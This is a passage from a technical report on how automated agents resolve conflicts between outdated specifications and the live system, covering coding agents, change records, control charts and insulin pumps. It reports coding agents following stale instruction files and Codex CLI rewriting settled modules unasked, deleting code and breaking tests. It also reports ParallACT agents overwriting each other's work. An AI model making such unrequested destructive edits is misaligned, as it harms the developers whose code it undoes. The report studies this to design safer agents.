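AI coding agents work from written specifications too. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads one named AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to record how to build a project and which conventions its code follows. A Kubernetes controller can only enforce the description it is given, but a coding agent also reads the code, so it could in principle notice that the file is out of date and take that into account.

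In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether agents follow outdated instruction files over the current code. They cite evidence that teams rarely maintain these files. In 441 company repositories, 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were added. In 23.0% of 356 public repositories, a checking program found instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Active projects have this problem too. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its instruction files continued to specify version 18 for 13 days.

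Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a passing set of tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code in each project consistently followed one set of conventions, and the instruction file specified the alternatives. For example, the code might report progress through Python's logging system while the file specified `print()`. Building the feature required four or five choices between conventions, drawn from 16 kinds. For each kind, some projects reversed which convention the code followed and which the file specified, so a model's general preference for logging, say, could not have produced the result. The feature requests did not mention conventions.

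Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, worked unattended on every project. Each agent did each project twice without the extra instruction and twice with it, for a total of 320 runs. The instruction was one sentence added to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

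Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. The table shows the results for each of the two agents.

| Result | Claude Code | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
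| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code noticed the problem almost every time. In one reply it listed four modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", treating the working code as wrong. In the 79 runs where it reported a conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched CLAUDE.md. It followed the file less than half the time only when choosing how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration.

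Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment, and in 20 runs it also changed existing modules to match it. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored each project's original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 cases. In one project the agent had replaced a named list of column types with plain text values, and the tests could no longer find the list.

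If a project's team had deliberately moved to the newer convention, a rewrite like this would mistakenly undo that change. The failed tests are slightly weaker evidence of damage than they seem, because an agent that converted a whole project and updated its tests to match would also fail the original tests. But nobody had asked for a conversion, and it could also have broken anything outside the project that relied on the original code.

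Every failing run was one of these rewrites. The runs in which the agent wrote new code in an outdated style all passed, so a team that relied on its tests would have missed most of the effect.

With the sentence in place, 91.4% of all choices matched the code, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). The rewrites stopped, and the runs used slightly fewer tool calls and less time.

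### Why the agents followed the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code inserts the instruction file into a user message and introduces the instructions with a statement that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also puts the file in a user message, but with a plainer heading. The model receives the existing code only as tool output, after the agent chooses to open the relevant files.

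Developers train models to rank instructions from users above tool output, because otherwise anyone could redirect an agent by hiding a command in a web page. But the ranking depends on where a text comes from, so it also gives an outdated line in an instruction file priority over the code it once described. The wording can make this worse. "Use print() for progress messages" reads as a command, though its author may only have been recording what the code did at the time.

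Xu and Wu correctly predicted from this explanation that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence ranked as an instruction would reverse the outcome. Claude Code was already reporting conflicts in nearly every run, so the sentence's request to report them can't explain the change in its choices, but its rule about precedence probably does.

The experiment doesn't establish that rank is the cause, because a direct instruction to prefer the code would probably change an agent's behaviour under most explanations of why it had preferred the file. A better test would deliver the file's exact wording as tool output and check whether agents still followed it. If they did, the text's commanding tone would be a better explanation than its rank. Claude Code's emphatic introduction is not a necessary cause, since Codex CLI has none and still followed the file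 in 93.9% of its choices.

Stronger models may not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than the model Xu and Wu tested. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes Astra as better at following instructions in general, and says it may be more sensitive to those in files such as AGENTS.md. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check these files for instructions that could affect the model's behaviour.

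### When the file is right

In all 40 projects the instruction file was the outdated source, so following the code was always correct. In other cases the code is outdated. A team might discover that storing money as decimal fractions causes rounding errors and add a rule to use whole cents, months before anyone converts the old code. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions would keep writing fractions, which would help to block an intended change that so far exists only in the specification.

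A short calculation gives the break-even point. Let $q$ be the probability that the code is the right source when the two disagree. Assume that agents behave the same way whichever source is right, which is reasonable here because nothing in the projects marked the file as stale. Without the sentence, the share of correct choices is

$$0.042q + 0.901(1-q).$$

With the sentence it is

$$0.914q + y(1-q),$$

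where $y$ is the share of choices that still match the file, which can be at most 0.086. The two are equal when $q$ is about one-half. If the code is right in 80% of disagreements, the sentence raises correct choices from 21% to at least 73%. If the code is right in only 20%, the sentence cuts them from 73% to 25% or less.

Nobody seems to have measured $q$. The evidence on neglected files suggests that it is often high, but a file that has never changed may still be correct, and the disagreement may exist because somebody wrote code that broke a valid rule. One error can also do more harm than the other. Following an outdated preference for `print()` means a reviewer has to tidy the code, while ignoring a new security rule could expose customers' data.

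The sentence may also make $q$ fall over time. Once an agent writes a module that breaks a valid rule, that module becomes part of the existing code that the next agent sees. This resembles rule 4 of the funnel experiment, under which the marbles drift away from the target. Code should drift more slowly, since an agent can see all the older modules as well as the latest one, but agents that consult only the project's own code have no fixed target to return to.

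### The ownership rule in OpenAI's Codex prompt

OpenAI's rule that its coding agent should leave the user's changes alone settles some conflicts by who made the change. As of October 2025, *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025), an unofficial copy of a file from OpenAI's repository, included the instruction "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested". Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a copy from a later release, includes the same instruction.

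To apply this rule, the agent needs only a record of its own actions. It treats every other change as the user's, without needing to know whether the change is good, or when or why somebody made it. The rule is less helpful when a user's change gets in the way of the task, and OpenAI seems to have revised its instructions for that case. Under the October 2025 prompt, the agent must stop immediately and ask about any unexpected change. Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous comparison of two other versions, shows progressively looser instructions. In the version marked old, the agent should stop only if the change directly conflicts with its task. In the one marked new, it should work with the change and ask only if the change makes the task impossible. Both versions keep the rule against reverting.

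The relaxation removes a contradiction. The October 2025 prompt also describes a mode in which the agent may never ask for approval to run commands and must "always persist and work around constraints". An unattended agent in that mode could not easily obey an order to stop and ask. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex has a milder form of this conflict, since it discourages the agent from ending its turn with a question unless it is truly blocked.

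OpenAI may no longer use the newer wording. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own applications, does not include the ownership rule, but given that audience, the omission doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the rule from Codex. The guide recommends that the agent check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions, and that it preserve any behaviour that other code relies on unless the task requires changing that behaviour.

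The rule covers "existing changes", which in context means edits that the user has made but not yet committed to Git. An agent can therefore follow it exactly and still make the kind of rewrite that Xu and Wu saw, changing old, settled modules to match an instruction file. But an agent that treats every unfamiliar edit as the user's will leave some faults in place. In SWE-Touch, agents often kept conflicting code attributed to the user.

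The rule is also only text in a prompt, so it works only if the model obeys it. Users can protect their changes without relying on the model by committing them to Git. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation advises users to have no uncommitted changes before they delegate a task, and to commit often, so that the agent's work is easier to isolate and undo. These commits also let users recover their own changes if the agent reverses them.

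### Edits made while the agent is working

The ownership rule can protect only changes that the agent notices. If an agent reads a file, works for ten minutes and then writes the whole file back, it will erase anything a person typed in the meantime, without having decided to revert it. The agent's copy became a stale specification as soon as the person edited the file.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared agents with operating systems and ran experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In these experiments, models usually re-read a file before changing it, which gives another person's recent edit a good chance of surviving. In the stale-instruction results, by contrast, agents read the current code and still deferred to an older text. Xu and Wu's account would explain the difference, because in the *Ring-0* experiments the old and new versions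 both reach the model as tool output, so neither outranks the other.

The models tend to re-read, but nothing forces them to. Li and colleagues warn that an agent that reads a file, modifies it and writes it back can overwrite an edit made in between. They call for software to check the file's version on every such operation and refuse to write if the file has changed since the agent last read it. They also argue that rules written in a prompt can't serve as a security boundary, because an agent can bypass them.

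*Aegis OS* (2026) shows what can happen without such a check. In one test, three coding agents started with the same version of a file, and each changed a different function. With ordinary file sharing, only one of the three edits survived, while software that merged the edits preserved all three. In ten further trials, agents changed the same line. Ordinary file sharing detected none of these conflicts, while the merging software detected all ten and rejected the second edit without changing the file. The test deliberately started all the agents from the same copy, so the result doesn't show how often people lose work in practice.

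The merging software compares each agent's version with the original they all started from. If two agents have changed different lines, it keeps both changes. If they have changed the same line, it reports a conflict. Making the same comparison with the last agreed state would help a desired-state system work out which side has changed.

### A procedure for resolving conflicts

Different kinds of statements in a specification need different orders of precedence because they serve different purposes. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as running the tests before saving a version, from descriptions of the code, which an agent can check against the code. A designer needs at least two more categories, one for changes under way and one for values that people or other programs adjust.

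| Kind of statement | Example | What should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Modules report progress with `print()` | The live system |
| Standing rule | Run the tests before saving a version | The specification |
| New convention, not yet applied everywhere | Store money in whole cents | The specification for new work; existing work stays as it is until a principal asks for its conversion |
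| Adjustable value | Number of running servers | The live system, within any limits the specification sets |

Specification writers should mark each statement's category, because it is often unclear from the grammar. For example, "Use print()" could belong in any of the first three rows. Adjustable values are best left out of the file. According to OpenAI, a project's instruction file in Codex overrides the user's general one where they conflict, so a team could keep Xu and Wu's sentence as a general default and list its exceptions in the project file.

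Each statement also needs a date, preferably the date somebody last confirmed it. If a description dates from January and the team changed the code in March, the description is probably stale. But when code from January conflicts with a new convention from March, the code probably hasn't been updated yet. Git already records when each line of a file last changed, but that is a rough substitute, since reformatting a file makes all its lines look new and an old line may still be correct.

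An agent should not use dates to resolve conflicts between standing rules and newer changes. A bug is newer than the rule it breaks, and so is an intruder's change to a server. An agent that always preferred the newer source would leave both in place.

When the category and the dates leave doubt, the agent should report the conflict before it changes anything. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported conflicts in its final reply, after it had written the code. That may be acceptable for a draft that somebody will review, but a report would have been little use after an autoscaler had terminated a third of Reddit's servers. If the disputed condition is causing serious harm, the agent may have to act before reporting, and should choose the correction that is easiest to undo.

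A useful report identifies the statement and its date, describes the part of the system that disagrees with it, and proposes a correction. OpenAI recommends something similar for GPT-6 when instructions in a skill file (a set of directions for one kind of task) lead the model away from what the user wanted. The model should link to the file, quote the instruction, and distinguish what the instruction requires from the model's own interpretation.

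Once a principal has decided which source is wrong, somebody should correct it. Otherwise a controller will find the same difference at its next comparison, and a coding agent at the start of its next session.

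## Recording changes so that the agent can take them into account

Many of the agents described so far detected a change correctly but had no information about its purpose. The most direct remedy is a change annotation, a record attached to a change that states who made it, when and why, and what effect they expected. Hospital staff already put such records on their control charts, mostly to inform each other.

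### Annotated control charts

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for health-service staff, recommends marking on a chart when a change began. Staff then spend less time arguing about what caused a new pattern, and are reminded which changes had no effect and aren't worth repeating.

Marking a change on the chart doesn't alter the control limits. If the old limits stay in place after a successful change, new readings will keep producing signals, and an agent that acts on them will keep trying to undo the change. Somebody has to recalculate the limits from the new data. The guide uses dice to show why the timing matters, with high scores representing successful treatment. The first 15 points are rolls of an ordinary die. The next 12 are rolls with 20 added, to represent a better treatment pathway. The last three represent a deterioration and are rolls of a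 die with faces of 4, 5 and 6, with 10 added.

Someone who never recalculates the limits will miss the deterioration. Successive rolls of a fair die differ by about 1.94 on average, so limits from the first phase run from roughly −2 to 9. The last three scores, between 14 and 16, are far above those limits and still look like an improvement. Limits calculated from the 12 pathway scores would run from about 18 to 29, so the last three scores would fall below them.

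Recalculating the limits too early produces false signals. In the guide's example, an impatient analyst sets new limits from four points, and the chart then signals in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although nothing has changed. Four readings give a poor estimate of the noise. For independent, normally distributed readings, the standard error of the average moving range is about half its value with four readings, a third with eight, and a fifth with twenty.

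The published advice fits these figures. *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?* (Bahuleyan, 2025) reports that NHS England's specialists have no formula, but say staff should wait for at least eight points and ideally 15 to 20. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* sets a minimum of 20 for charts of single readings, and recommends keeping the baseline limits fixed during improvement work. If a change has probably moved the average but not the spread, Wheeler's *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* suggests the shortcut of keeping the old noise estimate and recalculating only the centre line.

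For a corrective agent, the more serious risk is that new limits will make a fault look normal. Under the flow chart in *Making data count*, staff recalculate the limits if they see a significant improvement or deterioration, can identify the change that caused it, and find that it has lasted. Suppose a new booking system lengthens waiting times and staff know it is the cause. If the longer waits lasted, staff who followed the flow chart literally would recalculate the limits, and the control chart would stop signalling the problem.

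Wheeler gives a better test, four questions that Perry Regier used at Dow Chemical. Do the data show a distinctly different kind of behaviour? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Is it intended and expected to continue? New limits are justified only if all four answers are yes. If the new behaviour is undesirable, the right response is to remove its cause.

Automation makes it easy to skip asking whether the result of a change is desirable. AUS-DOH-Safety-and-Quality's *Rebaselining Control Limits* describes a charting tool that recalculates the limits whenever a column in the data marks a new period. This is convenient for staff who have already decided they want the new level. But a corrective agent that used the recalculated limits would accept the results of every recorded change, including the bad ones.

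### Estimating the effect of a known change

Recalculated limits treat the periods before and after a change as two separate processes. Intervention analysis, which Box and Tiao (1975) applied to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index, keeps a single model and adds a term for the change:

$$x_t = r + \omega S_t + N_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, $\omega$ is the size of the effect, and $N_t$ is noise, which may be correlated from one reading to the next. The date of the change comes from the record, and $\hat\omega$ is the estimate of $\omega$ from the data.

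If the noise is independent, $\hat\omega$ is the mean after the change minus the mean before it. Its standard error keeps shrinking as readings accumulate, so patience pays. A drifting process is harder. Take the integrated moving average from earlier, in which a fraction $1-\theta$ of each shock persists, and forecast each reading from the ones before it. The forecast error $k$ readings after the first affected one is

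$$\omega\theta^k + e_t.$$

The first affected reading shows the whole effect. Later readings show less and less of it, because the forecasts have begun to absorb the change. Combining $n$ of these errors by least squares gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\omega) = \frac{s^2(1-\theta^2)}{1-\theta^{2n}}.$$

With $\theta = 0.8$, the standard error is $0.64s$ after five readings and never falls below $0.6s$. An agent watching such a process learns nearly all it can about the change within a few readings, and it can never confirm a small predicted effect, such as half a standard deviation.

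The step term also absorbs the effect of any fault that begins at the same time. If a pump fails in the hour when an operator turns a dial, $\hat\omega$ includes both effects. An agent that accepted all of $\hat\omega$ as intended would leave the pump's effect uncorrected, so, as before, it should accept only the part of the shift that the operator predicted.

Not every effect is a step. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, a guide to evaluating health policies, add a pulse for a temporary effect and a ramp for a change of slope. An effect can also build up gradually, reaching

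$$\omega_0(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^k)$$

after $k$ further readings, where $\omega_0$ is the initial effect and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\delta = 0.5$, the first reading shows only half of the final effect. An agent that compared it with the final prediction would suspect a fault in a change that was going to plan.

Schaffer and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what shape a change's effect should take and how long it could reasonably be delayed, so that analysts can't choose whatever fits best afterwards. The prediction has to be specific to each measurement. In their own research, negative media coverage of statins caused a temporary rise in the number of people who stopped taking them but a lasting drop in dispensing, so the first needed a pulse and the second a step. Australian doctors began prescribing less of the sedative alprazolam before new restrictions on it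 took effect, because the government had announced them. A record containing only the official start date would not have explained that early fall.

### What a record should contain

The table lists the fields that an agent needs, with an invented record for Reddit's server migration.

| Field | Use to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Whom to ask | The engineer running the migration |
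| Authority | Whether to accept the record | Approval from the infrastructure team |
| Start and end | When to expect the effect | 3 pm to 5 pm |
| Scope | Where to expect it | The autoscaler and the servers being moved |
| Expected effect | What to compare with the readings | Autoscaler off; moved servers leave the old register but keep serving visitors |
| Expiry | When to stop relying on the record | 6 pm, unless the author extends it |

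With access to this record, Puppet could have left the autoscaler off. If something else had restarted it, the autoscaler could have checked whether the servers missing from the old register were still serving visitors, and left those that were running.

The end and the expiry are different because work overruns. The end is the author's estimate of when the work will finish. After the expiry, a stopped autoscaler counts as a fault again. For a permanent change, the expiry should be the date by which somebody will have updated the reference state.

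Large organisations already record much of this. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure at the bank ING. Engineers register each change with a description, a plan for carrying it out and a plan for backing out of it. The system calculates a risk level, a product owner approves the release, and engineers make the change within an agreed window. Afterwards, they check whether it works and enter a closing code such as "successful" or "failed". Most of the fields in the record describe the work. Only the field for planned service disruption comes close to a prediction that an agent could compare with its readings.

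### How much a record is worth

The detector in the earlier example raised 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so the probability of a fault, $p$, was 27%. Now suppose every change has a record with a specific prediction, and the observed effect matches it for 90% of the good changes and 10% of the faulty ones. Of the 49 good changes, 44.1 match on average, as do 1.8 of the 18 faulty ones, so after a match

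$$p = \frac{1.8}{1.8+44.1} \approx 0.04.$$

Without a match, $p$ is $16.2/(16.2+4.9)$, or 77%. The table compares this with two poorer kinds of record. The first is a bare "planned" label, which 95% of the good changes and 90% of the faulty ones carry. The second is a prediction, such as "may affect performance", so vague that it fits 95% of the good changes and 60% of the faulty ones.

| Evidence | Faulty changes | Good changes | Probability of a fault |
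|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Specific prediction, match | 1.8 | 44.1 | 4% |
| Specific prediction, no match | 16.2 | 4.9 | 77% |
| "Planned" label | 16.2 | 46.6 | 26% |
| No label | 1.8 | 2.5 | 42% |
| Vague prediction, match | 10.8 | 46.6 | 19% |
| Vague prediction, no match | 7.2 | 2.5 | 75% |

If leaving a fault is five times as bad as undoing a wanted change, the agent should reverse a change when $p$ exceeds one-sixth. The label then makes no difference, because $p$ is above one-sixth with or without it. The vague prediction makes no difference either, because $p$ is still 19% when a change matches it. With the specific prediction, the agent reverses only the changes that don't match, and the total harm falls from 59 to about 24. Most of the remaining harm comes from the two faults that the detector missed and the 1.8 that happened to match.

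The label helps so little because people plan nearly all their changes, including the ones that go wrong. The percentages are invented, but a specific prediction keeps its advantage even if people often predict wrongly. If only 60% of the good changes turned out as predicted, the cost would be about 39, still well below 59.

### Edit history in ParallACT

AI coding agents often have access to one record of changes, the Git history. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this history helps agents preserve each other's work. It introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of coding tasks in which two agents share a repository and each receives a request from a different developer. In 85 pairs, the requests call for conflicting edits to the same code, although one solution can satisfy both. For example,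 one developer wants a function to apply stricter rules to variable names, while the other wants it to have an option to accept names with dots. In the other 70, the agents have to write parts that work together.

In some runs, the second agent started from the files the first had left, and in others the agents alternated for four turns. The researchers ran both versions with and without access to the edit history. They counted an overwrite when an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added, and a redo when one agent removed at least three of the other's lines and the other put them back on its next turn.

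The history was expected to discourage reversals, but it increased them. Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, and redos from 15% to 39% of the four-turn runs. In transcripts, agents with the history often compared their predecessor's edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. The history also made old versions easy to restore. Agents restored them with Git commands in 31% of redos with the history and 7% without it.

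These counts measure changes to the text, so a rewrite that preserved the code's behaviour would still count as an overwrite. But the overwrites seem to have done harm. In two-turn runs with an overwrite, the first developer's request passed its tests 37% of the time, compared with 73% in other runs, while the second developer's success rate was similar in both. Some of that gap may arise because harder pairs of tasks lead to both overwrites and failures.

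Edit history did not improve the final result of a single hand-off. When requests conflicted, the share of runs that satisfied both developers fell from 54% to 50% with Claude Opus 4.8, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Across six set-ups with open-weight models, the average fell from 60% to 53%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Edit history made no clear difference on the tasks that had to work together. In the four-turn runs, it improved some results and worsened others.

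The history in this test lacked the most important fields of a good record. The prompt mentioned that another agent had already worked in the repository, and suggested using the log to find out what that agent had changed and why. It didn't include the first developer's request or indicate that the two agents had different requests. An agent that knows of only one request can reasonably take earlier edits to the same code as an attempt at it. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on an edit history alone, but much weaker evidence against records that include the purpose of a change.

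Another part of the study gives some support for stating the purpose. When the agents worked at the same time and could message each other, Mediratta and colleagues gave each one the other's full request. On the conflicting requests, Claude Opus 4.8 then satisfied both developers in 56% of cases, up from 32% with the best ordinary messaging arrangement. The open-weight models averaged 48%, compared with 28%. The prompt also told the agents to solve both requests together, which could explain part of the gain. A cleaner test would repeat the hand-offs with the first developer's request written into the edit history.

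### Change records in operations

People who run software services have tested change records mainly as a way to find the cause of an incident. The 2024 study at ING tried methods first developed at IBM. In the 153 cases where engineers had identified the change that caused the incident, it was the change closest in time to the incident in only 9.8%. When changes were ranked by how well other details in their records, such as the responsible team and the wording of the description, matched the incident, the right change came first in 22.2% of cases. A similar ranking at IBM had reached 58%.

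Kapel and colleagues then asked engineers to check links that two other methods had proposed. A method based on shared words was right in 9 of 37 cases. A more elaborate method was right in none of 12, although about half of its links had been correct on historical data. Both samples were small and came from one department. Most of the errors linked unrelated parts of the same application, for example by connecting a problem with access to machines to a change to a messaging component. A description of the work does not give an agent enough information to tell which effects the work caused.

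A record of a change is easier to use when it gives the exact scope, because nobody has to infer the scope from a written description. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the deployment software gives the health checker a list of the machines that have received a change. The checker can then compare those machines with unchanged ones, and a failed check can trigger the reversal of that change alone.

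### How records fail

The most common problem is probably a missing record, which an agent should not treat as a failed prediction. If good and faulty changes are equally likely to lack a record, a missing record leaves $p$, the probability that the change is faulty, at 27%. An effect that contradicts a record raises it to 77%. If a fault does only twice as much harm as a mistaken reversal, the agent should leave the unrecorded change alone and reverse the one whose effect contradicts its record.

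Records can also be wrong. At ING, engineers link incidents to changes by hand, often under pressure to restore the service. Of about 4,000 changes listed as causes of incidents, roughly 700 were actually the repairs for them. An agent that reversed one of those 700 changes would have undone the repair and could have brought the incident back. An agent can't rely on the closing code either, because a change can cause an incident after engineers have marked it successful.

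A correct record can't prevent a mistaken correction if the agent reads it only afterwards. When agents in ParallACT could exchange messages, most sent one before they began editing, but about a third of all messages were never read. Only 21 to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit, because agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. A corrective agent should be required to check for a relevant record immediately before each correction.

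If the agent can write its own records, it can excuse its own mistakes, and an intruder with the same access can pass off an attack as maintenance. Only principals and people they have authorised should be able to create or extend a record.

If the agent continues to honour a record after it expires, a temporary change that somebody forgot to end becomes permanent. But if the agent reverses the change as soon as the record expires, it may undo a migration that is only running late. Where a reversal would do damage, the agent should contact the record's author before the expiry.

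Agents can also trust a valid record too much. Many organisations schedule maintenance windows, periods set aside for changes, and an agent that ignores every alarm during a window will miss faults unrelated to the planned work. A window is also a risky time to ignore alarms. At ING, 1.7% of the changes made on Saturdays caused incidents, compared with 0.6% on Thursdays, probably because teams do disruptive work at weekends. Incidents caused by changes were also nearly twice as likely as others to be critical (11.7% against 6.1%).

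The agent should accept only the predicted effect, and only on the components the record covers, and apply its usual limits to everything else. During Reddit's migration, such an agent would have accepted that the moved servers had disappeared from the old register, but still responded if visitors began to see errors.

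## Letting people signal intent and having the agent ask

A change record helps only if the agent looks it up before acting, whereas an intent signal alters what the agent does immediately. An intent signal is a message or action a principal uses to tell the agent, before or during a change, that they want the change. Examples include turning down a thermostat and switching on a car's indicator.

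### New targets, holds and advance notice

A principal can replace the agent's reference state with a new target. They can also impose a hold, which temporarily stops corrections without changing the reference state. Or they can give advance notice of a change so that the agent has time to prepare.

Suppose somebody wants a cooler bedroom. If they open the window, the temperature falls below the thermostat's setting and the heating works harder. If they turn the thermostat down instead, the heating stays off and the room cools, because the thermostat now measures deviations from the temperature they want.

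The same is true of the noisy process considered earlier, in which a principal wants to raise the output by $d$. An agent with the new target responds to $x_t - (r+d)$ instead of $x_t - r$. If the principal sends the target and does nothing else, the agent moves the output itself, and after $k$ corrections it has on average achieved

$$d\left[1-(1-g)^k\right].$$

If the principal also turns the dial, the output moves by $d$ immediately and the agent has only noise to respond to. The table shows how much of the wanted change is present on average with a gain of 0.2.

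| What the principal does | At once | After 3 corrections | After 10 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the dial only | 100% | 51% | 11% |
| Sends the new target only | 0% | 49% | 89% |
| Does both together | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The timing matters because if the principal sends the target, waits for ten corrections and then also turns the dial, the output overshoots by 89% of $d$.

A hold also preserves the whole change, but the agent starts removing the change when the hold ends, so a permanent change needs a new target. A hold needs a time limit because the agent doesn't correct faults or drift during it.

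Advance notice is most useful when the agent's actions take effect slowly. Insulin pumps have this delay, and doctors have tested giving them advance notice in randomised trials.

### Meals and exercise in automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that keeps adjusting the dose. Pumped insulin acts slowly, so a program that waits for a meal to show up in the readings responds late. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) explains that commercial systems have worked best when users announced their meals. The user enters the carbohydrate content, and the pump delivers a dose before they eat.

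The person wants the meal but not the rise in glucose that follows, so these trials measure the value of advance notice, not how well a signal prevents mistaken reversals. In *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026), 20 adolescents ate the same small breakfasts with and without announcing them. Over the next four hours, their glucose was in the target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) 82.9% of the time after announced breakfasts and 66.8% after unannounced ones. Two hours after eating, it had risen by 31 mg/dL with an announcement and 72 mg/dL without. By four hours the difference had almost disappeared, so the systems did correct the rise, but late.

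Low glucose, which can cause confusion or unconsciousness, was more common after announced breakfasts (2.5% of the time, against 0.4%). A likely reason is that the pump can't remove insulin when a dose turns out to be too large. Lal and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a trial of 16 adolescents, where dangerously low readings were slightly more frequent when participants entered exact amounts of carbohydrate.

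A program designed for unannounced meals can make up much of the difference. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) assigned 73 adults to continue or stop announcing meals for 12 weeks. Both groups used open-source software that responds to unexpected glucose rises with frequent small doses of insulin. Time in range was 69% with announcements and 66% without. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The trial covered full days and nights, so it would dilute a difference confined to the hours after meals. DISN UK's *World’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* reports that the company CamDiab has since won approval for a commercial program that needs no meal announcements.

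Rough signals can also work. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024), glucose stayed in the target range 69.9% of the time with simplified meal announcements and 70.7% with carbohydrate counting.

Exercise is closer to this report's main problem. People want their glucose somewhat higher than usual before exercise as a safety margin, and an agent with the usual target would bring it down. On one common pump, announcing exercise raises the target to 150 mg/dL and suspends automatic correction doses, which combines a new target with a partial hold. If the user announces it well ahead, it also serves as advance notice.

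In *A single-blind, randomised, crossover study to reduce hypoglycaemia risk during postprandial exercise*, Tagougui, Taleb and colleagues (2020) had 37 adults exercise for an hour, starting 90 minutes after breakfast. Participants spent 13% of that hour and the next with low glucose when they had not announced the exercise, and 7% when they had announced it at breakfast. The meal dose was the same in both conditions, so the announcement accounts for the difference. Announcing the exercise and also reducing the meal dose by a third cut the figure to 2%, but the share of time with high glucose was about 21 percentage points higher than with no announcement.

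Earlier notice probably helps more. *Automated insulin delivery around exercise in adults with type 1 diabetes*, by McCarthy, Christensen and colleagues, reports a pilot trial with ten adults. When exercise was announced 90 minutes ahead and the meal dose was reduced, participants had low glucose 1.1% of the time. With the same reduced dose but 45 minutes' notice, the figure was 7.8%, and with a full dose and no announcement until exercise began, it was 22.9%. These percentages overstate the time spent low, because the researchers counted participants as low for the rest of the visit after their first low reading. Ten people are also too few to settle how much notice is best.

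*Closed-loop glucose control in young people with type 1 diabetes* found that automated insulin delivery during unannounced exercise caused no more low glucose than ordinary pump treatment. Neither group announced the exercise, so the trial can't show how much an announcement would have helped.

People also forget to signal. *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* followed 60 children as they moved to automated insulin delivery. The share of days with at least one missed meal dose rose from 12% to 22%. Perhaps the families relaxed because the system compensated for missed doses, though the children were also getting older, which may have contributed. Their glucose control still improved overall. Designers should expect people to signal less as an agent copes better without signals, and should make sure a missed signal does little harm.

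### Turn signals and lane-keeping

Lane departure prevention gently steers a car back when it nears the edge of its lane. The driver may be drifting by mistake, for example while drowsy, or changing lanes on purpose. The system uses the turn signal to distinguish the two, and doesn't steer the car back while the signal is on. This takes no extra work, because drivers already signal for other road users.

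But drivers often don't signal. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published an analysis of 135 lane changes that ended in a crash or, far more often, a near-crash. Drivers had signalled in 85% of planned moves to the left but only 24% of unplanned ones. The sample excludes uneventful lane changes, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. They suggest, though, that a hold is least reliable when a driver changes lanes suddenly, which may be when steering resistance is most unwelcome.

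A system's response can teach people to signal. The Day's *Warning systems may help improve turn signal use among teen drivers* reports a study in which unsignalled lane changes fell by more than a third while lane departure warnings were on, and increased again after researchers turned them off. But drivers may also get rid of the system. "If people consider it a turn-signal nanny, they may not accept the feature", a researcher told ITS International. The same article mentions false alarms where road works have shifted the lanes and the camera follows the old markings, which are an outdated specification of where the car should be.

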